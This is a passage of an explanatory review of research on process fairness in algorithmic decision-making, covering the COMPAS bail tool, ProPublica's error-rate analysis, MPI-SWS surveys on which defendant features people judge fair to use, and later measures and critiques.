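# Process fairness and human perceptions of algorithmic fairness: research from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

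## What does it mean to ask whether an algorithm's process is fair?

Process fairness is a measure of how far people accept the information an algorithm uses to help decide something about a person. Nina Grgić-Hlača, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a short workshop paper mostly from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany. Computer scientists working on fair algorithms were then studying decisions, such as who got bail or a loan, and whether mistakes fell harder on one group than on another. The MPI-SWS group instead studied the information used to make those decisions. They asked members of the public which facts about a defendant a computer may fairly use, and in later studies they asked why people object to some facts and who disagrees with whom.

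### Bail, COMPAS and the Broward County data

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to guess how that person will behave. A computer program can make a similar guess from the records of earlier cases. The program's inputs, such as the defendant's age or number of prior offences, are called features. Developers give a learning method the features of many past defendants and what each went on to do, and the method finds a rule that links the two. The trained model, called a classifier, uses a new defendant's features to sort the case into one of two classes, "will reoffend" or "will not".

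COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe (now equivant), that US courts use to estimate this risk. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software produces risk scores from 1 to 10. *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, sorts the 137 questions into ten topics. Some questions are about the current charge and the defendant's own record, while others are about friends, family, neighbourhood and school grades. None is about race or gender.

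It is unclear how many of the answers affect the risk score. In 2016 Northpointe told the non-profit news organisation ProPublica that its formula included education levels and whether a defendant had a job, but ProPublica reported that the company kept the calculations secret. Two years later the company, by then called equivant, stated in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions are used to assess a person's needs. In one of their surveys, however, the MPI-SWS researchers told respondents that the program takes into account information such as whether a defendant's friends have been arrested. If equivant is right, the survey responses are still good evidence of what people think about using that information, but they are not judgements of the actual COMPAS risk score.

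ProPublica tested the tool in 2016, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had screened in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 it had assessed before trial. They matched names and dates of birth with public criminal records to see who had a new arrest within two years. They then checked 400 cases at random and found that 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

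The ProPublica dataset has far fewer features than the questionnaire. Grgić-Hlača's group found nine that could be used to predict reoffending: the number of prior offences, the description and degree of the current charge, three counts of juvenile offences, age, gender and race. The dataset has nothing on family, friends or school, but it does include race and gender, which the questionnaire leaves out. Some of the group's surveys use the nine ProPublica features (or eight of them) and one uses the ten questionnaire topics, so their percentages do not all refer to the same information.

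### Fair outcomes

Outcome fairness, which many authors call distributive fairness, is the fairness of the resulting decisions. One common way to check it is to compare error rates across groups. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the classifier marks "will reoffend," and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it marks "will not."

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 people in each of two groups:

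| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People who do not | 50 | 80 |
| Marked "will reoffend" | 50 | 20 |
| Marked, and do reoffend | 35 | 14 |
| Marked, and do not reoffend | 15 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| False negative rate | 15/50 = 30% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Share of marks that are right | 35/50 = 70% | 14/20 = 70% |

Among people who will never reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be wrongly marked as reoffenders as those in Group B. Yet the same share of marks is correct in both groups, and the classifier misses the same share of reoffenders in each. The gap arises because more people in Group A reoffend. Group A therefore gets more marks, including more mistaken ones, and has fewer people who will not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly marked.

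ProPublica counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. Of 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest within two years, 805 had received such a score, a false positive rate of 44.8 per cent. For white defendants the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5 per cent. The false negative rate was lower for black defendants, at 28.0 per cent, than for white defendants, at 47.7 per cent. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company based its case on the last line of the table above, which shows that 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again. ProPublica replied that things look very different to the defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

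Both sides calculated correctly. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) call ProPublica's standard "error rate balance" and the company's "predictive parity". They cite proofs from 2016 and 2017 that a tool cannot meet both except in very special cases, such as when the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. In ProPublica's figures, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were arrested again. Both shares are too high because ProPublica left out a cut-off on the screening date. Correcting this lowers the overall rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the core of ProPublica's finding still holds.

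The MPI-SWS group adopted ProPublica's standard to measure outcome fairness. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) adds the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants to the gap in false negative rates. A score of 0 is perfectly fair and 2 is the worst possible. The invented classifier above would score 0.225, and COMPAS would score about 0.41, going by ProPublica's rates for black and white defendants.

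### What error rates leave out

One question on the COMPAS form is "Was your father or mother ever arrested?" Imagine a classifier that relies on the father's record and has identical error rates for every race and gender. Two defendants face the same charge and neither has a criminal record, but the classifier marks only one as likely to reoffend, because his father went to prison. Many people would call that wrong because nobody chooses his father. Equal error rates don't address this objection, since anyone can compute them from the predictions and later arrests without knowing what information the classifier used. Anti-discrimination law also offers this defendant little help, because it protects characteristics like race and gender but not a parent's convictions. In an early survey reported in the 2016 paper, a strong majority thought it fair to use a person's own criminal history and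 unfair to use the family's.

Conversely, a process can use inputs people approve of and still produce unfair outcomes. Everyone might approve of counting prior offences, for example, but if the police arrest one group more readily than another, the count will carry that difference into the decisions.

The group took its vocabulary from research on organisational justice, which studies how employees judge their treatment at work, and in particular from a taxonomy that Jerald Greenberg published in 1987. Distributive fairness concerns an outcome, such as the size of an employee's bonus, and procedural fairness concerns how the manager decided on it. The 2016 paper also likens process fairness to deontological ethics, in which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and outcome fairness to utilitarian ethics. The comparison is loose, because in the same paper the group expects people to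 change their minds about a feature once they learn that it makes predictions more accurate or widens racial gaps, and neither discovery would change a strict deontologist's mind.

### Describing instead of prescribing

Someone still has to say which inputs are fair. Most research on algorithmic fairness is prescriptive, meaning that the researcher picks a principle, often from anti-discrimination law, and builds algorithms that satisfy it. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) object that this assumes a social consensus about fairness which nobody has checked. They propose a descriptive approach, which studies what people consider fair and how they reason about it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review of this research, covers 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United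 States alone and eleven dealt with criminal justice.

A survey can show that people think something is fair, but not that they are right. The group acknowledges this. They do not call the common pattern of reasoning in their data "objectively true", they expect it to vary with culture, and they do not claim that online survey workers are the right people to ask. But they also use the answers to choose a classifier's inputs, which treats what people think is fair as a guide to what should be done. That requires a reason to defer to the public, which the surveys cannot provide. Members of the same team raise a related concern in a later paper, *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025). They note that earlier surveys, including the team's own on criminal justice, gave respondents no information about historical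 injustice in the system. Designers who follow such opinions may entrench that injustice.

### One question about one feature

To study whether an algorithm's process is fair, the group asked people whether it is fair to use a particular feature in a particular decision. Opinions about fairness depend on the context and mix many considerations, so answers to a broader question would be hard to interpret. A question about one feature is easy to understand, and researchers can still work out from the answers which considerations influenced people's judgments (the 2018 study tested eight, including relevance and privacy). Developers can also act on the answers directly by dropping a feature from the model.

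The group asks people for moral judgments and uses data to measure how features affect decisions. People know things that a dataset doesn't contain, such as whether a fact is private or whether a person could have chosen otherwise. But they are bad at predicting how using a feature will change the decisions, which can be measured better from the data.

Psychologists and lawyers, however, mean much more by a fair procedure. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who ran experiments on legal disputes in the 1970s, stressed the chance to present one's own case. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six rules: consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information, a way to correct mistakes, representation of the people concerned, and respect for ethical standards. The question about features covers some of these. A respondent who rejects a feature as unreliable cares about accurate information,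 and one who finds it intrusive is applying an ethical standard. The question does not cover consistency, a hearing, an explanation or an appeal.

Suppose two courts use classifiers whose only input is the number of prior offences, a feature that nearly everyone accepts. One court shows defendants their records, hears them, explains the score and allows an appeal. The other does none of this, and has merged one defendant's file with that of someone who has the same name. Both courts have the same process fairness, because respondents judged the feature in general, not the entry in this man's file. Such mix-ups do occur; ProPublica found an error rate of 3.75 per cent in its own matching of records. Because process fairness depends only on which features are used, it also ignores how much weight each one carries and in which direction.

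This is a serious objection to *Beyond Distributive Fairness*, which treats "procedural fairness" and "process fairness" as synonyms. It is a weaker objection to the surveys, because the inputs need scrutiny whatever else the court does. No hearing or appeal would make it right to jail someone for his father's record, and a developer can change the inputs before a court uses the tool on any defendant. The group was more careful in a later paper, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020), which describes the use of features as "one aspect of procedural fairness". On that reading, a high score means that people accept the use of the information, though they might still reject the proceedings.

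### The researchers and the order of the work

Grgić-Hlača is the only author common to all the studies. She wrote the 2016 workshop paper, which surveyed 100 US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with Zafar and Krishna Gummadi of MPI-SWS and Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge. The same four presented *Beyond Distributive Fairness* at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. It had 200 respondents for each of two datasets and included a method for choosing features. *Human Perceptions of Fairness* followed in April 2018 at the Web Conference (WWW) in Lyon, with Elissa Redmiles of the University of Maryland as a new co-author and without Zafar. It asked 576 people about the ten questionnaire topics and about their reasons. The study of disagreement, *Dimensions of Diversity*, first appeared online in 2020, but the final version, from 2022, uses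 answers that 329 Americans gave in December 2021. Gabriel Lima joined for that study and then led the 2025 experiments with Markus Langer and Yixin Zou. One of these had 716 participants and concerned a racially biased hiring algorithm. Two more, on hiring and bail, had 1,193 participants in total and appear in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They examine whether an algorithm may favour people from historically marginalised groups, which shifts the focus from a decision's inputs back to its outcomes.

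## How can people's judgments be turned into a measure of a classifier, and what does fairness by this measure cost?

Surveys yield opinions about single features, but a classifier usually combines several. In 2016, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used a strict rule to extend these opinions to the whole classifier. Under this rule, a person accepts a classifier only if they accept every feature it uses. The classifier's process fairness is the share of people who accept it.

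### From answers to a score

Let U be the set of all respondents, U₁ the set of those who consider the first feature fair to use, U₂ the same for the second, and so on. For a classifier with k features,

process fairness = |U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₖ| / |U|

The sign ∩ selects only the people who belong to all the sets, and the vertical bars count them. A score of 1 means that everyone accepts the whole list, and 0 means that nobody does. A classifier with no features scores 1 because there are no features to reject.

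Because a feature's effects can change people's minds about it, the measure has three versions:

- *Feature-apriori fairness* uses the answers people give before they know anything about effects.
- *Feature-accuracy fairness* looks at which features make predictions more accurate. For those it counts the people who would accept the feature if it did so.
- *Feature-disparity fairness* looks at which features widen the gap in error rates between groups. For those it counts the people who would accept the feature even so.

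For all other features, the second and third versions use the first answers. Whether a feature has the effect is tested on the data. In the 2018 version, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues train a classifier on the feature alone and compare it with one that has no features. They ignore any rise smaller than 5 per cent of the difference between having no features and having all of them.

Suppose ten people judge three features. People 1 to 9 accept prior offences, people 1 to 8 accept the current charge, and people 1 to 4 and person 10 accept age.

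| Features used | Who accepts all of them | Process fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | 1.0 |
| Prior offences | 1 to 9 | 0.9 |
| Prior offences, charge | 1 to 8 | 0.8 |
| Prior offences, age | 1 to 4 | 0.4 |
| Prior offences, charge, age | 1 to 4 | 0.4 |

Adding age to prior offences alone loses persons 5 to 9, which costs 0.5. Adding it to prior offences and charge costs only 0.4, because person 9 had already dropped out over the charge. Nobody can drop out twice, so the cost of adding a given feature stays the same or shrinks as the set grows. Mathematicians call a quantity that grows in this way submodular. Here the quantity is unfairness, which is 1 minus the score. If set A lies inside set B, and feature f is in neither, then

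unfairness(A with f) − unfairness(A) ≥ unfairness(B with f) − unfairness(B)

The number of possible classifiers doubles with each new feature. Nine features allow 512 sets and thirty allow more than a billion, too many to train a classifier on each. Submodularity helps because it means the unfairness of a set is at most the sum of the unfairness of each feature alone. In the example, this upper bound is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the true figure is 0.6. Fast search methods use simple bounds of this kind instead of trying every combination. For exactly submodular quantities, researchers have proved limits on how far the answers from these methods can fall short of the best one.

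### The surveys

For the 2016 paper, 100 American workers on Mechanical Turk, all with a record of reliable work on the site, judged the nine features in the ProPublica dataset. They said whether it was fair to use each one to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. They then answered again on the supposition that the feature made the estimate more accurate, and once more on the supposition that it made black people more likely than white people to be rated a high risk. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report these shares of "fair" answers:

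| Feature | No effect stated | If it raises accuracy | If it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
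| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The features rank in the same order in every column. The prospect of greater accuracy changed the most minds about the features people liked least. It doubled support for using race and raised support for using age and gender from a minority to a majority. Many of the people who at first called these features unfair were therefore not applying an absolute rule.

The 2018 paper repeated the exercise with 200 workers and changed the third question to ask about a feature that made one group more likely to be *falsely* predicted to reoffend. The earlier wording did not specify whether the higher ratings were mistaken. The researchers also removed the under 5 per cent of respondents whose answers contradicted each other, such as those who called a feature unfair in general but fair if it increased disparity. The ranking was much the same, although very conservative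 respondents were more accepting of the features than very liberal ones.

Another 200 workers judged how fair it was to use each of 30 features to predict whether a person stopped by police was carrying an illegal weapon. The features came from the New York Police Department's records of people whom officers stopped, questioned and sometimes frisked in 2011. Suspicion of a violent crime ranked high, "acting furtively" lower, and sex and race near the bottom.

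### The price in accuracy

Nine features are few enough that the group could train a classifier on every combination of them, 512 in all. It used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. In the 2016 results, a classifier with no features classified 55.6 per cent of defendants correctly. One that used only prior offences reached 63.0 per cent, with a process fairness of 0.95. The most accurate classifier reached 68.1 per cent with six features, including age, race and sex, but only 12 per cent of respondents accepted all six. Even supposing that the features improved accuracy, only 34 per cent accepted them all.

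Choosing the widely accepted classifier over the most accurate one therefore means about 51 more wrong predictions per thousand defendants. Whether that is too many depends on whom the errors harm, and a court can't tell from accuracy alone how many of them would lead it to jail someone needlessly.

A developer can set a limit on unfairness and look for the most accurate classifier within it, or set a minimum accuracy and look for the least unfair classifier that reaches it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues solved both problems with existing fast algorithms, at 21 different limits each, and compared the answers with the true optimum from an exhaustive search. For the New York data, they could search exhaustively only among the 16 most informative features, which still meant 65,536 classifiers.

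The fast algorithm's answers came very close to the optimum on both datasets. Theory did not guarantee this, because accuracy is only approximately submodular. When the group minimised unfairness, the algorithm sometimes missed the required accuracy, but never by more than 0.001 on the smaller sets of features or 0.006 on the full set of thirty.

As the limit on unfairness loosens, the best set of features can lose members as well as gain them. On the Broward County data, the algorithm first selects prior offences, and accuracy jumps. It then adds the charge and juvenile felonies, with little gain. At an unfairness limit of about 0.55, it drops these additions and pairs prior offences with age, which is unpopular but highly predictive, and accuracy jumps again. Accuracy hardly rises after that, so most of the accuracy lost to process fairness on this dataset comes from excluding age.

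### The link with fair outcomes

The group also computed each classifier's outcome unfairness, the combined gap in error rates between white and non-white defendants. Classifiers with high process fairness all had small gaps, while those with low process fairness had gaps ranging from small to very large. The New York data showed the same pattern. A small gap did not imply high process fairness. For example, the most accurate classifier of 2016 had a fairly small outcome gap of 0.23, but its process fairness was 0.12.

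Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the features most people accepted carried very little information about race, so a classifier restricted to them could do little to tell the groups apart. They warn that accepted features may be closely tied to race in other data.

Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. A classifier with no features treats everybody alike, so its outcome gap is zero and its process fairness is 1. Each added feature can only lower process fairness, and it also gives the classifier a new way to tell people apart. A classifier's process fairness can never exceed the acceptance of its least accepted feature. By the 2016 table, only the classifier with no features and the one that uses prior offences alone can score above 0.86. Any classifier that scores above 0.44 must leave out age, gender and race, so at most 64 of the 512 classifiers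 can do so.

The high-scoring classifiers are therefore a small group, each using a few features from criminal records. Prior offences alone predict reoffending better than chance, so the small gap of that classifier is not just due to a lack of useful information. But neither paper compares classifiers with the same number of features, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of their content.

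### Vetoes and proxies

Under the strict rule, someone who objects only to using the degree of the charge counts the same as someone who objects to all nine features. If ten people each rejected a different one of a classifier's ten features, the classifier would score 0, even though each feature had 90 per cent approval. Because the answers were yes or no, a mild reservation also counts as much as outrage.

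The veto is defensible because a single illegitimate ground, such as a father's prison record, can spoil an otherwise sound decision. But it gives developers less reason to leave out other objectionable inputs once they have included one. With race among the inputs, the score is at most 0.21, so adding gender and age can lower it by no more than 0.21.

A second weakness is that leaving out race does not remove information about race. Bian and You (2025) note in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that the remaining features can act as proxies, carrying much the same information as the one left out. A respondent who approves of a feature may not know how closely it tracks race.

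Feature-disparity fairness partly addresses this, because it checks the data for features that widen the gap between groups and, for those features, counts only the people who accept their use anyway. But the 2018 version tests each feature separately, so it would miss cases where two features that seem harmless alone could together reveal race.

### When blinding does harm

Blinding can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example based on survey data from 18,000 Americans. Screening for diabetes is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds about 1.5 per cent. A model that ignores race and ethnicity estimates a thin 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15 per cent and so recommends against screening, but about 2 per cent of Asian patients with that score have the disease. The model fails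 to recommend screening for nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients who would benefit from it. It also recommends screening for about 9 per cent of white patients even though it is not worthwhile for them.

The same problem can arise in bail decisions. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores gender overstates women's risk. If the police arrest black men for minor matters but let white men go for the same things, three arrests are weaker evidence of danger for a black man than for a white man, and a tool that ignores race cannot adjust for that.

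Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether people would still want blinding if they knew this. In July 2020 they recruited 1,009 Americans, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Half considered race and half gender, and each person chose between a bail tool that took the characteristic into account and one that did not. Among those given no further information, 90 per cent of the race group preferred the race-blind tool (76 per cent of the group strongly), and 65 per cent of the gender group preferred the gender-blind one.

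Other respondents first read a short passage in which experts argued that blinding could harm black or female defendants. Their average preference was close to neutral for both characteristics. Preferences shifted by similar amounts in separate samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

The passage was one-sided, though. It stated that the blind tool discriminates, offered no counter-argument, and came immediately before the question. The groups were also small. 
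There were 126 people who had no context and 120 who read the passage, and the researchers divided each group between race and gender.

Another 613 people saw figures instead of an argument, which makes their answers better evidence. The blind tool always released half of the defendants in each group, while the tool that used race or gender released 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 per cent of the black or female defendants. Support for using race or gender rose with that share, but support for using race never rose as high as it did among people who read the passage. When the figures showed that using race would lead to fewer black defendants being released, people answered almost exactly like those who had no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that most people already assume that using race will hurt black defendants, and that many favour blinding for that reason.

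The MPI-SWS surveys had also asked about consequences, and their limited results are consistent with this. Support for using race fell only from 21 to 17 per cent when respondents were told to suppose that it increased disparity, as one would expect if they had already assumed so (although with so few supporters it could not fall far). But Grgić-Hlača's group never asked about a feature that reduces disparity. Feature-disparity fairness treats such a feature as if it had no effect on disparity, and uses the answers respondents gave before they were told to suppose anything. Releasing more black defendants would therefore not improve a race-aware tool's score, even if some respondents would have approved of the tool for exactly that reason.

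### Measuring how a model uses its features

Surveys are expensive, and each new task needs another one. Later researchers looked for measures of procedural fairness that a computer can calculate from the data.

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, choose features by maximising accuracy minus a weight times unfairness, where the developer sets the weight. In tests on four datasets, higher weights generally reduced unfairness, with some loss of accuracy. However, their six definitions of unfairness are statistical and don't include anyone's opinion of the features. The MPI-SWS group had set out to supplement this kind of standard.

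Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that the MPI-SWS score doesn't account for what the model does with its inputs. They instead define a process as fair if the model reaches its decisions in the same way for similar people from different groups.

To test this, they pair 100 people from one group with the most similar people in the other. A method called SHAP then splits each prediction into the contributions of each feature. A statistical test compares the two groups' contributions and yields a number between 0 and 1. A model fails if the number is 0.05 or below. When they gradually increased the weight that a simple model gave to race or sex, the number fell, so the measure responds to how much a feature matters.

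Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the ProPublica data, with race among its seven features, and it passed their test with an average of 0.619. They present this as a counterexample to the MPI-SWS definition, since the model used an "unfair" feature without favouring either race in its reasoning. The counterexample works only for readers who already accept their definition. A model that jailed people for their fathers' convictions would also pass if it did so in the same way for every race, and process fairness was meant to capture the objection to such a model. A pass also means only that the test found no difference, and in their own trials the test needed enough pairs before it reliably caught deliberately unfair models.

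On most of their nine datasets, models with a fair process also had roughly equal outcomes, but the ProPublica data were an exception. There they trained a model on the three features least correlated with race, and its process fairness score was 1.000, the maximum. Its outcome gap was still about 0.30 when converted to the MPI-SWS scale of 0 to 2, compared with about 0.39 for the ordinary model.

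They also found that every feature in this dataset was so highly correlated with race that they had to relax their usual cut-off. This is hard to reconcile with the MPI-SWS explanation that widely accepted features carry little information about race, although the two teams measured association differently and defined the racial groups differently.

In the follow-up *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) penalised models during training for using different decision processes for similar people. They measured outcomes by the gap between two groups' shares of positive predictions. Across seven datasets, the average gap fell from 0.191 to 0.122, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap narrowed on every dataset except ProPublica's, where it widened slightly from 0.239 to 0.261.

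## Why do people judge some information unfair to use?

Two people can reject the same feature for different reasons. One may think a father's prison record is no guide to how his son will behave. Another may think it is a guide, but that nobody should suffer for a father's crimes. Good evidence that such records predict reoffending could persuade the first person but not the second. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to find out which reasons people have.

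### Eight properties

They proposed that people judge a feature in two steps. A person first assesses certain qualities of the feature, such as how relevant or private it is, and then weighs them to reach a verdict. The researchers call these qualities latent properties, and they took eight from law, philosophy and social science. For each property they gave a COMPAS question to which someone might object:

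| Property | What it means | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Someone can assess the information reliably | "Do you think that a hungry person has a right to steal?" |
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | "What were your usual grades in high school?" |
| Privacy | The information is private | "Did you use heroin, cocaine, crack or meth as a juvenile?" |
| Volitionality | A person can change the feature by choice | "Was your father or mother ever arrested?" |
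| Causes outcome | The feature can cause the person to breach bail | Whether the current charge is a misdemeanour, a non-violent felony or a violent felony |
| Causes vicious cycle | Using the feature can trap people in worsening circumstances | "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | Using the feature can harm groups that the law protects | "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" |
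| Caused by sensitive group membership | Belonging to such a group can cause the feature | "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" |

Reliability, relevance and privacy come from American rules on which evidence a court may hear. Volitionality comes from luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that people should answer for their choices but not their bad luck. The question about friends shows how a vicious cycle might work. If courts hold people longer because their friends have criminal records, those people will meet more offenders in jail and come out with more such friends.

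### Ratings of the COMPAS topics

The surveys ran in September and October 2017. For each of the ten topics in the questionnaire, respondents read that judges in Broward County use a computer program that takes the topic into account, and saw a sample question about it.

In a first pilot survey, people rated how fair it was to use each topic and then chose their reasons from a list of the eight properties. They chose relevance in 74 per cent of responses, and reliability and causing the outcome in more than 40 per cent each. In a second pilot, people rated the properties without being asked about fairness. The main survey included both kinds of question in random order, with answers on seven-point scales. Its respondents were 196 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people from a survey firm's panel that roughly matched the US census.

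The Mechanical Turk workers gave these ratings, where 1 to 3 means unfair, 4 neutral and 5 to 7 fair:

| Topic | Mean | Unfair | Fair | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 3% | 95% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 3% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 24% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 29% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 3.87 | 44% | 46% | 0.14 |
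| Criminal attitudes | 3.63 | 51% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 64% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 67% | 26% | 0.27 |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 70% | 23% | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | 2.70 | 71% | 21% | 0.29 |

The consensus score comes from Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread over the available categories. If pᵢ is the share of people in category i, and there are n categories, then

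consensus = 1 − H / log n, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An agreement score of 1 means that everyone gives the same answer, and 0 means that the answers split equally between unfair, neutral and fair. Workers came close to general agreement only on the current charge and the defendant's own record. Most workers judged five of the ten topics unfair, although anti-discrimination law restricts none of them. The census-matched panel ranked the topics in a similar order, but its members agreed less with each other.

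### Predicting a person's verdict

Grgić-Hlača's group then tested whether a person's property ratings predict that person's verdict on fairness. They used logistic regression, training it on half the answers and testing it on the other half:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × reliability + b₂ × relevance + … + b₈ × group membership

Here p is the probability that the person calls the feature fair, and the weights b are the same for everyone. With neutral answers counted as fair, the model correctly predicted 88 per cent of the Mechanical Turk verdicts and 87 per cent of the panel's. Always guessing "fair" would be right for about 57 per cent of the Mechanical Turk verdicts, and guessing the majority verdict on each topic would be right for about 72 per cent, based on the table above. The property ratings therefore carry information about how individuals differ. The model mispredicted 1 per cent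 of the "completely fair" ratings but about a third of the neutral ones.

A second model, fitted to both samples combined, estimated the effect of each property with the others held constant. The odds of a "fair" verdict are its probability divided by the probability of an "unfair" one. The odds ratio is the factor by which those odds are multiplied when a property's rating rises by one point.

| Property | Odds ratio |
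|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.47 |
| Causes outcome | 1.29 |
| Reliability | 1.27 |
| Volitionality | 1.18 |
| Privacy | 0.95 |
| Causes vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Caused by sensitive group membership | 1.03 (not significant) |

Suppose someone is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair. One more point of relevance raises the chance that they call it fair from 50 to 71 per cent, and two points raise it to 86 per cent. Volitionality matters much less, since moving from the bottom of its scale to the top has only slightly more effect than one point of relevance.

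### Shared reasoning and disputed facts

The model applies the same weights to everyone, so its predictions for two people can differ only if they rated the properties differently. Its predicted judgments on each topic were still about as divided as the real ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people mostly reason about fairness in the same way but disagree about the facts they reason from. People disagreed most about causes. No topic reached a consensus of 0.5 on any causal property (the researchers count volitionality as one), and consensus on the two properties about discrimination stayed below 0.2.

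This conclusion is hopeful because facts are easier to settle than values. The researchers suggest measuring the properties objectively where possible, then applying the common rule to reach verdicts most people would share. They also see a problem with methods that use a diagram of causes and effects to make algorithms fair, because these methods often assume that everyone accepts the diagram.

People disagreed most about the causal properties, but these had modest or undetectable weights in the model. Relevance had by far the largest weight, and whether a feature is relevant is only partly a factual question. Data can show whether people from dangerous neighbourhoods breach bail more often, but not whether a court should treat that as relevant to one defendant's freedom. Causal beliefs could still matter indirectly, if people call a feature relevant because they think it causes crime. The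 odds ratios would not show this, since they are estimated with relevance held constant.

### Do people decide first and find reasons later?

The same people rated both the properties and the fairness of each topic. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades might therefore call them irrelevant, unreliable and private to justify that dislike. The model would predict this person's fairness judgment very well, even though the person made that judgment before considering the properties.

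The second pilot rules out one version of this problem by showing that asking about fairness did little to shift the property ratings overall. Its respondents rated the properties without being asked about fairness, and their answers had almost the same distribution as those in the main survey. But they had read the same story about judges and bail, and they could have formed a moral opinion unprompted. The pilot also can't show how a person's property ratings relate to their judgment of fairness, because none of its respondents were asked to judge fairness.

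A better test is to change what people believe about a feature and see whether they change their minds about the fairness of using it. The group's 2016 survey came close to doing this, and more people accepted the use of race when they supposed that it made predictions more accurate.

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied the facts in a story about cancer detection. Their 85 participants came from a university computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so they were not typical of the public. In one version, a model trained only on patients of Race A was right 88 per cent of the time, and one trained only on patients of Race B 78 per cent. Participants rated three possible systems for both races: one with 88 per cent accuracy for each, one with 83 per cent for each, and one that kept the gap.

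When the separate models did equally well, or participants had no figures for them, people preferred equal accuracy. When they saw a gap between the separate models, they tended to rate the system that kept that gap as fairer. The researchers had supplied the facts, so participants could not have invented them to justify their judgments. But the study is about outcomes rather than inputs, and it is unclear which causes people think justify a gap. According to the abstract, people were more supportive of keeping gaps that matched an imbalance in the training data, whereas according to the introduction, they found gaps less acceptable when they blamed imbalanced data.

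Giving people facts does not always change their views. In two experiments on hiring and bail, Lima and colleagues found that people's views of algorithms that favour marginalised groups depended on which groups, if any, they considered marginalised, which fits the idea that people dispute the facts. Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that employers or courts had long discriminated against certain groups, and this had no effect on their opinion of such algorithms. But the paragraphs did not name the groups, so they could not settle a disagreement about who is marginalised.

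### What does "relevant" mean?

The finding that relevance predicts fairness is close to circular if people use "relevant" to mean "fair to use". Albach and Wright (2021) examined this possibility in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, which extended the 2018 study to new kinds of decision. Albach's master's thesis of the same title gives the full results.

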